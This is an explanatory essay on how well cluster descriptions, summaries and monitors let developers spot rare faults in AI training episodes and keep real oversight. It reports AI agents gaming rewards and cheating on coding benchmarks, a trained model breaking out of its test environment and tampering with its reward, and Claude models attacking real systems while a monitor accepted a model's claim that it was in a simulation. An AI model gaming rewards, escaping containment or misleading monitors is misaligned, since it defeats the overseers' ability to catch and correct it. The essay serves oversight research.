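Some faults hardly change an episode's embedding. Suppose the task is to wash the dishes, but the generator produces a kitchen in which they are already clean. The agent stands still at the sink, and the scoring model gives it 85 out of 100 because the dishes are clean. If this happens often, the agent learns that standing still in a kitchen earns a high score. The frames look much like the end of a successful dishwashing episode, so the episode joins the dishwashing cluster and can't be distinguished from its neighbours on the map.

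### Ten faulty episodes in a thousand

The model that describes the dishwashing cluster might still come across the fault by chance. Suppose the cluster holds 1,000 episodes, 10 of which reward standing still, and the model reads 20 at random. The chance that it sees none of the ten is

$$\frac{\binom{990}{20}}{\binom{1000}{20}} \approx 0.82$$

If the describing model reads 50 episodes, as many as the summaries Clio's model reads, the chance that it sees no faulty episode falls to 60%. It would have to read about 260 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

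Even if a sample of 20 episodes includes one faulty episode, the model describing the cluster will probably leave it out, because a cluster description covers what the members have in common. The chance that the sample includes two or more faulty episodes is less than 2%.

Reading the 20 episodes nearest the centroid can be worse than reading a random 20. If standing still changes the embedding even slightly, all ten faulty episodes may lie outside the central 20, and repeating the step will never give them to the model. Each new random sample could include some of them, and five separate samples of 20 would reduce the probability of missing all ten to 35%.

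Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. They add that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent, because mistakes in the pipeline or deliberate evasion could hide it. A developer who finds no cluster about rewarded idleness therefore can't conclude that the generator never produces it.

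Clio's successes involve behaviour that repeats. In one case, it found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster led staff to a coordinated network, which they removed. A fault that occurs in thousands of similar episodes might stand out in the same way.

### The patients without chest drains

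Medical researchers use the term **hidden stratification** for data that contains important subgroups nobody has labelled, and they have measured how much a good average can hide in such data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The model's overall score was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

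A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. The model scored 0.94 on patients with drains and 0.77 on those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients already being treated, rather than untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

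Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether k-means could have found this subgroup. They clustered the model's internal features for the collapsed-lung images and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, a difference that a person comparing the two might well notice. On bone X-rays, however, the same method barely separated the known subgroups. For example, metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one.

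The successful case was also favourable, because a drain is easy to see, the subgroups were large, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The general problem remains open in medicine, where the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have recorded about each image (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). For generated worlds, the recorded information may be little more than a prompt.

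### How often do algorithms find a known subgroup?

Slice-discovery algorithms search automatically for subgroups, or slices, on which a model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, ran the largest of the tests described here. Domino embeds each item with an encoder trained on items paired with text. It then clusters the items by their embeddings, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions together, so that items in a slice share similar content and the same type of mistake, and looks for a phrase that describes each slice.

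Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known subgroup on which a model did badly. Their method, Domino, identified the subgroups in only 36% of the cases, and earlier methods in no more than 23%. They warn that such a tool could give people a false sense of security.

Domino had two advantages that a developer of worlds would lack. It was given a list of the model's mistakes, whereas nobody has marked which of the million episodes are faulty. The subgroups it looked for were also more common. Even in the cases built around rare subgroups, they made up 1 to 10% of their class, while ten faulty kitchens make up 0.001% of a million episodes.

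Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, included plain k-means in a newer comparison on four sets of images. For each known subgroup, they took the cluster that matched it best and counted how many of that cluster's ten most typical members belonged to the subgroup. The average shares, across different datasets and models, were:

| Method | What it uses | Share of the top ten |
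|---|---|---|
| K-means | Similarity only | 5–21% |
| GEORGE | Similarity, within each labelled class | 17–84% |
| Domino | Similarity, labels and predictions | 41–86% |
| CB-SLICE | Mistakes only, with labelled concepts such as "blonde hair" | 78–100% |

Konforti and colleagues think k-means did badly because it groups items by similarity alone, with no information about errors. Their test may be somewhat unfair to k-means, since they allowed at most 20 clusters and chose the number by silhouette score. A map with 1,000 clusters can separate finer groups. However, their measure makes every method look better than it would in use, because it uses the correct answers to pick the best cluster. A reader of 1,000 descriptions would have to find that cluster unaided. A slice that looks coherent also need not mark a real weakness, as Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found in *Where Does My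 Model Underperform?* when they had people interpret slices.

Without a list of known mistakes, a developer of worlds could look for them where two imperfect measures disagree. Tamkin and colleagues did this to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. For each cluster, they compared how concerning Claude rated the conversations with how often the classifiers flagged them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where the measures differed, the researchers found real gaps. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

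For generated worlds, the two measures might be the agent's score and the share of the episode it spent moving. A cluster with high scores and little movement would be worth inspecting. But ten motionless agents in a cluster of 1,000 would change its average movement by at most 1%, so the developer would have to compare the measures episode by episode to find them.

### Watching the outliers

The easiest remedy is to rank the episodes by distance from their cluster's centroid and watch the farthest ones first. This should bring up the upside-down kitchen. It may also catch episodes that mix two kinds of world, and small groups that k-means has attached to a distant cluster. Dividing each distance by the typical distance in that cluster keeps the list from filling with ordinary episodes from the most varied clusters. Watching the top 1% of a million three-minute episodes would take 500 hours,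 so the list has to be much shorter.

Distance from a cluster's centroid is a weak signal of faults that change the embedding only slightly. Suppose the cluster's members typically lie at a distance of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a fault will usually shift an embedding at nearly a right angle to its offset from the centroid. A shift of 0.1 then raises the distance only to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation, so the faulty episode stays in the middle of a ranking by distance.

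Results from other fields agree. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that distance-based methods catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how an image was taken. It also points to a likely reason clustering misses such changes, which is that training teaches networks to ignore details that don't matter for their task. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested several monitors on 604 recorded runs of AI agents. A distance-based score ranked an unsafe run above a safe one only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Another monitor did so 78% of the time, so the recordings did contain usable signs of trouble.

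Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compared several viewing orders directly. They split the runs of coding agents into more than 63,000 single actions, had a model summarise each one, and embedded the summaries. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating, such as copying the answer from a project's history. The averages for three collections were:

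| Viewing order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Far from the actions already chosen | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Poor fit with other groups' clusters (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Spread out, favouring actions more common than in other groups | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Many unusual actions are harmless, and spreading the choices out by distance alone did worse than choosing at random on all three averages, although the difference on Commit0 was within the variation between runs. HDBSCAN did worse than random on one collection, even though the researchers tuned it separately for each collection, knowing where the cheating was.

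Comparing groups of runs worked much better. It also led to the discovery that agents on the Commit0 benchmark could recover the original code from the project history. After the maintainers removed that access, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

A developer could compare generator versions, or an agent before and after training, in the same way. If the trained agent stands still in kitchens far more often than the untrained one, those episodes will form a dense region that the untrained agent's runs lack. The method fails if the fault is equally common in both groups. Zhong and colleagues also warn that behaviour confined to very few runs may not form a visible cluster. The cheating made up about 1% of the actions in ImpossibleBench and 2% in SWE-bench. A fault that appears in ten episodes in a million would be at least a thousand times rarer.

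### Clustering inside a cluster

If a large cluster hides small groups, the developer can cluster its members again. Splitting the 1,000 dishwashing episodes into 20 groups of 50 could bring the ten faulty ones together. They would then make up a fifth of their group, and a model that read 20 random members of that group would miss all ten only 0.3% of the time.

GEORGE's results in the table of slice-discovery methods give this idea some support. GEORGE clusters items within each labelled class, and it did better than k-means on most of the datasets. The two methods also differ in other ways, so clustering within classes may not account for all of the gain.

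Clustering again can't separate episodes that the embeddings don't distinguish. If the faulty kitchens are scattered evenly, there will be on average one for every two groups of 50, and the groups' descriptions are unlikely to mention them. The new groups may instead reflect wall colours or the time of day. Embedding the answers to a new question about each kitchen, such as "what does the agent do with its hands?", would give the algorithm different information.

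Splitting all 1,000 clusters into 20 groups each would produce 20,000 descriptions. These would total 1.2 million words and take about 80 hours to read at the earlier rate, so it makes more sense to split only clusters that are unusually large or varied, or that contain the tasks the developer cares about most.

### Asking more questions

Using several facets is the most direct way to handle episodes that belong to two kinds. The answer to a question about places can include both "kitchen" and "flooded cellar", and the developer can count the episode under each. Cutting a long episode into scenes before embedding also works, because each scene is then clustered separately. Soft clustering is less reliable, because if the episode's average embedding lies among the corridors, its most likely cluster will still be corridors.

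Facets can also expose a fault that looks normal on screen. A program can use the recorded actions to measure how long the agent stood still, then list every dishwashing episode with a score of at least 50 and almost no movement. This would find all ten faulty kitchens in seconds, without anyone watching a video. Someone would still need to check the list, since an agent may have a good reason to wait.

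It is hard to think of the right combination of facets. Twenty yes-or-no facets make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and some of these will look odd by chance. Asking one general question instead, such as "is anything wrong with this episode?", may be unreliable. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggle to tell anomalous agent runs from normal ones. Zhong and colleagues saw the same problem when they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's history. The model described this as "a routine investigation step" and identified the cheating only after they gave it a report of the exploit. Newer models may detect more, but a developer would have to test that on known faults.

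Naming likely faults in advance works better than looking for them in embeddings. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest conditions in which an object detector might fail, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, and the method keeps the conditions in which errors rise with the score. On a benchmark of known faults, 73% of its top ten matches were correct, compared with 28% for an adapted method based on embeddings.

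Most of that success came from general knowledge. Conditions the language model suggested from a task description reached 62% on their own, while conditions drawn from the images reached 21%. The benchmark favours this approach, because experts had defined its faults and the researchers had removed all other errors. Still, a language model could list hundreds of ways in which a generated kitchen might reward the wrong behaviour, and the developer could turn the plausible ones into facets.

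A text search, like the one NVIDIA built for its training videos, is an easier way to look for a named fault such as "a kitchen with no floor". Since the search ignores cluster borders, it can find isolated episodes and small groups as easily as members of a large cluster. But it misses whatever the encoder misses. A search for "an agent rewarded for standing still" may also return agents that have a good reason to stand still, such as waiting for a kettle to boil, because the frames don't show the reward.

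### What random viewing adds

Random viewing can in principle reveal all four kinds of lost episode, because it doesn't depend on the encoder, the clusters or anyone's guess about what might be wrong. Unlike a map, it can also put an upper limit on how common an unseen fault is. If a developer watches 600 random episodes and none has a certain fault, the fault's true rate is below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. A million episodes could still include nearly 5,000 with that fault.

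Watching episodes at random is too slow for finding very rare faults. If ten episodes in a million are faulty, a viewer would watch about 91,000 on average before reaching the first, which would take more than 4,500 hours. The viewer also has to recognise the fault. Someone who watches the video without knowing the task and the score will see an agent standing in a tidy kitchen and miss the fault.

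None of these remedies reliably finds a fault that is rare, barely changes the embedding and hasn't occurred to anyone. For example, until someone thinks to compare scores with movement, the ten faulty kitchen episodes stay in a cluster with a name like "Washing dishes in a kitchen", which accurately describes the other 990 episodes.

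## Does a person who reads the cluster descriptions gain real oversight?

An accurate map of the worlds doesn't by itself give anyone oversight of the training. Someone who reads the cluster title "Washing dishes in a kitchen" learns something true about the worlds, but doesn't learn that some episodes reward standing still, and so has no reason to remove them.

Real oversight has three parts. The reader forms accurate beliefs about the worlds, such as how many are indoors. The reader notices what matters, such as worlds that give the agent points for standing still. The reader can also change what the agent trains on, by removing episodes, rewriting prompts or stopping the run before a bad habit forms.

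The map leads to a repair only if the descriptions mention the fault, the reader recognises it, and the developer fixes it in time, so the chances multiply. Suppose the descriptions mention 60% of faults, the reader recognises half of those, and the developer fixes 80% of the ones recognised in time. Then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24%, of faults are repaired. Descriptions that mentioned every fault would raise this only to 40%.

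### Patterns that no single conversation shows

The best evidence that reading cluster descriptions gives a person real oversight comes from Anthropic's safety team. A person who opened a few random conversations from the search-engine keyword network would have seen nothing wrong, but Clio's cluster made the repetition obvious. In a second case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. In a third, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases.

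Generated worlds could have the same kind of problem. Suppose the target is straight ahead of the starting point in 30,000 navigation episodes. Each episode is harmless on its own, but together they may teach the agent to walk forward without looking. Someone who watches five of them will probably see nothing wrong, but someone who reads the cluster descriptions would easily notice a cluster called "Walking straight ahead to a visible target" with 30,000 members.

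These cases meet all three parts of the standard, but only because a few authorised staff went beyond the descriptions, opening the underlying conversations and tracing them to accounts. Anthropic treats Clio's clusters as leads and doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone. The published cases are all successes and include no count of the networks that Clio missed.

Staff also used Clio when they didn't know what to look for. In the months before the 2024 US elections, they ran it on conversations about politics and voting. Most clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led staff to run Clio again, do some manual review and, where necessary, remove accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules forbid. A developer of worlds would probably have to work the same way, reading a map, asking a narrower question and making another map.

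The comparison with Anthropic's safety classifiers (correlation 0.71) revealed errors in both directions. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. However, the staff treated Claude's rating of each conversation as the truth. If Claude and the classifiers had both missed some kind of harm, the two measures would have agreed and nobody would have investigated.

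Zhong and colleagues come closer to measuring what a person gains from a map. They looked at a plot of coding agents' actions, coloured to show where one group of agents was unusually active, and clicked on points to read the original actions. They made each discovery in less than ten minutes and opened at most 12 actions to do so. One was the flaw in the Commit0 benchmark, which had raised five models' scores by 12 to 31 percentage points.

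This result strongly supports reading a map when the reader can open the raw material with one click. But the reviewers had built the tool themselves, and a newcomer might take longer or miss the important region. The reviewers also had a second group of agents for comparison, and the cheating was fairly common.

A discovery can be turned into an automatic check, with mixed results. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several monitors, models that look for cheating in an agent's record. The examples raised GPT-4o-mini's chance of ranking a cheating run above an honest one from 62% to 68%, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 97% to 93%. They suggest that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus on particular tricks.

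### Summaries of summaries

Clusters aren't the only way to condense a large record for a reader. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic watches for misuse when Claude operates a computer. A request to click a button might come from someone testing software or from a click farm, which uses fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Only the wider pattern reveals which. The method works as follows:

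1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, into a few hundred tokens.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the types of use and the possible harms. The report includes a harm rating and cites representative interactions.
3. Staff read the reports with worrying ratings. If they agree that something looks wrong, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

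The random sample in the last step is a sensible precaution because a model asked to support its own conclusion will cite the interactions that fit it.

Staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% of them complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its list of harms didn't cover them. This is encouraging for a developer who can't list every fault in advance.

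Staff opened the originals only after a report looked suspicious, which catches false alarms but would miss a harmful user whose report looked innocent. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable without giving a score for them. In a separate test, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models monitoring computer-using agents were right 77% of the time on average, and that hierarchical summaries improved monitoring by up to 13%. They still considered the monitoring unreliable.

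For generated worlds, the developer could summarise each episode and then write one report on all the episodes from the same prompt. K-means might split the episodes from the prompt "a covered market in the rain" across several clusters, depending on how the agent moved. A report on 300 of these episodes could show that the awnings change colour in a third of them.

### Researchers who saw only the map

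The three outside groups that used Anthropic's tool in 2026 had no access to the conversations, so their work shows what people can learn from descriptions and counts alone. Anthropic summarises their early results.

The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The group classed a narrower set, 12% of tasks, as high-stakes. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. METR found preliminary evidence that newer Claude models save programmers more time than older ones.

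Readers of a map can form specific new beliefs, including some that go against what they expected. Establishing whether those beliefs are true is harder. In the Oxford study, for example, Claude judged both its own warmth and the user's mood from the same conversation. If a friendly exchange leads Claude to rate both sides generously, some of the correlation between warmth and mood comes from the rating.

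Even specialists can misunderstand how a map was made. Anthropic reviewed the groups' drafts and asked them to correct some of their descriptions of the tool's method. Cluster descriptions can also overstate problems, and they change between runs, so a reader needs to know roughly how the pipeline works.

The outside groups could publish what they found, even if it was inconvenient for Anthropic, but the company still made the decisions about Claude. Anthropic's staff also removed or edited some clusters before handing over the results, mainly those describing how users got around safeguards. These made up less than 5% of the clusters in each study, but a safety reader would probably have wanted to see them first.

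### Tidy groups and wrong beliefs

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from groups that an algorithm found. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then used two slice-discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of photos on which it did badly. For comparison, they made other groups by picking at random from the model's mistakes.

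Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 groups, one at a time, as a grid of 20 photos with the model's mistakes outlined in red. For each group, they wrote down what kind of photo they thought the model failed on and marked the photos that matched their description. Three students saw each of the 60 groups, which produced 180 descriptions.

The researchers then looked for up to 40 photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough photos to check 136 of the descriptions.

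| How the photos were grouped | Average photos that fitted the description | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 8.8 of 20 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 of 20 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 of 20 | 73% |

The algorithms helped, although only Domino's improvement over random mistakes was statistically significant. The students also found the algorithms' groups easier to describe. But PlaneSpot's groups, which were about as tidy as Domino's, misled the students about half the time.

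A student's description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photos in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% across all the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues think this is because of how the algorithms choose photos. Suppose a group consists of trains at night that the model failed to recognise. A student will conclude that the model fails at night, but the algorithm may have left out hundreds of night trains that the model recognised.

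If a cluster contains 500 markets with warped buildings, a reader of the world map may conclude that the generator can't draw markets and remove all markets from training, even though the other market clusters are fine.

The students also disagreed with one another. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, such as a group of broccoli on pizza, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. A developer who relies on one reader therefore gets that person's interpretation. Johnson and colleagues point out that disagreement can be useful if a team discusses the competing explanations and checks each one.

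The study was small and used still photos. The students could look only at the 20 photos they were given, and several asked to see more. A developer's staff might do better because they could search the whole collection for counterexamples.

### What people learn from topics

Researchers have studied readers of topic models for much longer. In 2009, Chang and colleagues introduced the standard test in *Reading Tea Leaves*. As *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) describes it, a person sees six words, five typical of one topic and one from another, and has to pick the intruder. The models that predicted text best had topics that people found less coherent. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency* (2012) cites this result as a reason to run experiments with people instead of relying on automatic scores.

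*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) says that the intruder test measures whether a set of words lets people recognise a category. That is a modest goal, because a reader can recognise "market" without learning anything about the markets in the collection. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) adds a test of whether people notice when a list mixes words from different topics. It also notes that researchers have run intruder tests mostly on general text and rarely, if ever, on specialist collections. Recordings of agents in generated worlds are highly specialised.

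Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, measured what readers learn. They recruited 120 people to answer questions about one of two collections: summaries of US congressional bills, or 2,000 invented science-fiction plots. The questions required several documents, for instance on how the government deals with water contamination. Participants answered once from their own knowledge and again with one of four tools:

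- LDA, the older topic model discussed earlier, which gives a list of keywords for each topic.
- TopicGPT, in which a language model proposes and describes topics.
- LLooM, in which a language model summarises and describes clusters of extracts.
- BASS, in which people build the topics themselves by reading selected documents and accepting or changing a language model's suggestions.

People's answers moved closer to the reference answers whichever tool they used. The language-model topics had no significant advantage over LDA's keywords on the automatic measures, though people preferred them. Everyone could search the documents in the second round, and no group had only the search box, so some of the improvement may have come from searching.

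Independent raters then compared the answers in pairs. On the bills, they preferred answers from people who had used the language-model tools. On the science fiction, TopicGPT lost this advantage, having reduced 2,000 plots to one broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. BASS did best on both collections, which suggests that people learn more if they read some of the material and help shape the categories. But its users complained about the effort, and the tool gave no indication of when to stop.

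Among people working on the bills, 13% of TopicGPT users hardly engaged with the topic descriptions and repeated them word for word as their answers. This also made the group's answers more alike, so agreement between readers can be a sign of copying. If three people read "Finding a named stall in a market" and all report that the agent finds named stalls in markets, their agreement isn't evidence that the description is accurate.

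Better descriptions may help, at least when the reader is a language model. *COMPREHEND* (2026) wrote more specific descriptions for clusters of test questions and repeatedly checked them against the questions in each cluster. A language-model agent using these descriptions produced a better report on how a model had performed. A developer could have an agent read the map and report to a person, but the person would depend on one more model.

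### What a laboratory's reviewers missed

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic automatically reviews all its training environments before and during training, and a person decides what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than this system could vet them. These environments are tasks for language models rather than 3D worlds, but the problem of scale is the same.

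In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after repairs. But reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer, and other flaws were never flagged.

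The dismissed flags are failures to notice in which a person looked at the information and made the wrong decision. Someone reading a map with 1,000 descriptions would be under similar pressure, and after opening ten worrying clusters and finding nothing, may not look hard at the eleventh.

Anthropic could change the training even after a problem had appeared. In February, staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. They went back to a copy of the model from before it had learned the habit, which lost them three days of training, and changed the environments. So a developer of worlds who regularly saves copies of the agent could still use a map that is a few days late.

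Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with flaws that let models cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, it didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment concentrated the flaws far more than normal training would, but it shows why developers can't assume such flaws are harmless.

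Searching finished records is difficult too. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Staff had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe.

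### When the describer makes the same mistakes

A description is most likely to fail where the describing model and the rest of the system share a weakness. SIMA 2's tasks, actions and scores all come from Gemini models. If a Gemini model also describes the clusters, a single error about awnings could affect every step. The generator may have the same error if it learned from similar video. If it draws the usual event and the describing model is also biased toward that event, the description can match the video and still be wrong about what happened.

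Suppose the scoring model and the describing model each miss a share $p$ of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two models each miss 20% of faults, 4% of faults get past both when their errors are independent, and 12% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the models always miss the same faults, 20% get past both, so adding the second model catches no more faults.

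Li and colleagues found a related problem when they asked GPT-4 to name the topics of the congressional bills without showing it any bills. More than 95% of its answers were on the official list, but none of its guesses for the science-fiction plots were. A description of a familiar kind of world can therefore look right even if the model made little use of the episodes. Having the model describe some random clusters, as suggested earlier, would help to detect this.

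One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, caught all but the most serious of the four incidents. It missed that one because it relied too heavily on the agent's account. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and found no real harm. A describing model that reads an agent's notes, such as "I have reached the stall with the green awning", could repeat the agent's mistake in the same way. The developer can guard against this by leaving the notes out of the describing model's input.

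People can still open the raw episodes, which is a strong reply for worlds without user prompts because a three-minute video is quick to watch. This approach also worked for Clio's safety team and for Zhong and colleagues.

To check a description, a reader has to know which episodes to open. If the description is wrong because the model missed a fault, nothing points the reader to the episodes that have it. In a cluster of 1,000 episodes with ten faulty ones, a random sample of 20 will miss all ten 82% of the time.

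People can also misread raw material. In July, Anthropic concluded from the transcripts that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. The company later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote about themselves. Staff restarted the runs from chosen points with edited evidence to see whether the models' behavior changed. Mythos 5 didn't behave meaningfully differently when the evidence that the systems were real was clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

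A developer of worlds could run similar experiments. To learn whether the agent is heading for a particular stall, the developer can restart the market episode just before the awnings swap and keep the colours fixed. This takes more work than reading or watching, but the result doesn't depend on a model's description.

### A test with planted faults

No published study has measured how well people oversee generated worlds by reading cluster descriptions. A decisive test would be to hide known faults in a collection and compare what different readers find in the same amount of time.

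The collection might contain 100,000 three-minute episodes and 12 faults of four kinds:

- Faults visible in a single frame, such as a missing floor.
- Faults visible only over time, such as an awning that changes colour while the agent looks away.
- Faults in how the world responds, such as a door that opens when the agent walks away from it.
- Faults in the score, such as points for standing still.

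Each kind would include three faults, one appearing in 1% of the episodes, one in 0.1% and one in 0.01%. The developer should swap these rates among the faults across several versions of the collection, so that a fault doesn't seem easy to find just because it was common.

Planting a false score only requires changing the record of an ordinary episode. For the other faults, a small engine could store the facts of the world and a video model could draw them, as *Programmable World Model* proposes. Many of the fault-free worlds should come from the same engine. Otherwise, the encoder might separate the faulty worlds by their visual style, and the map would look better than it is.

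The pipeline would sort the episodes into 1,000 clusters, with about four hours of descriptions to read. People who hadn't built the pipeline and didn't know the faults would then get four hours each. One group would read descriptions, another would watch random episodes, and a third would divide its time between the two. The chance that a viewer sees at least one example of a given fault depends on its rate:

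| Share of episodes with the fault | 40 episodes (two hours) | 80 episodes (four hours) | 320 episodes (four hours at four times normal speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 55% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 8% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3% |

These figures are upper limits for random viewing, since the viewer also has to recognise the fault. They set a clear target for the descriptions. If readers of the map find a quarter of the faults at the 0.1% rate, they do far better than people who watch at normal speed, but no better than fast viewers could at best. Viewers should therefore be free to choose their speed.

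A fourth group could read the descriptions and open any episodes they liked. This would test whether access to raw episodes makes up for poor descriptions.

Each part of the standard needs its own measure. To measure true beliefs, readers would answer questions such as "In what share of episodes does the agent reach its target?" before and after reading the descriptions, as in the study by Li and colleagues. To measure noticing, readers would list the faults they think exist. A listed fault would count only if it appeared in new episodes that fit the reader's claim, which is how Johnson and colleagues checked their students. Some readers should get a collection with no planted faults, to show how many faults people report when there are none.

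To test readers' power to change training, each reader would choose which episodes to remove, up to the same limit. The developer would train one agent on each edited collection, one on the full collection and one on a collection without planted faults. All the agents would then attempt the same tasks in worlds without faults. Suppose the agent trained on the full collection stands still at the sink in 30% of kitchens, the agent trained on the clean collection does so in 5%, and the agent trained on one reader's edited collection does so in 20%. The planted faults added 25 percentage points of harm, and the reader's edits removed 10 of them, or 40%.

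Training an agent for every reader would be expensive, so the developer could do it for a few readers chosen at random from each group. The reading needs more people than most of the studies described here had. Each group needs about 80 people to reliably detect a difference when 40% of one group and 20% of the other find a particular fault.
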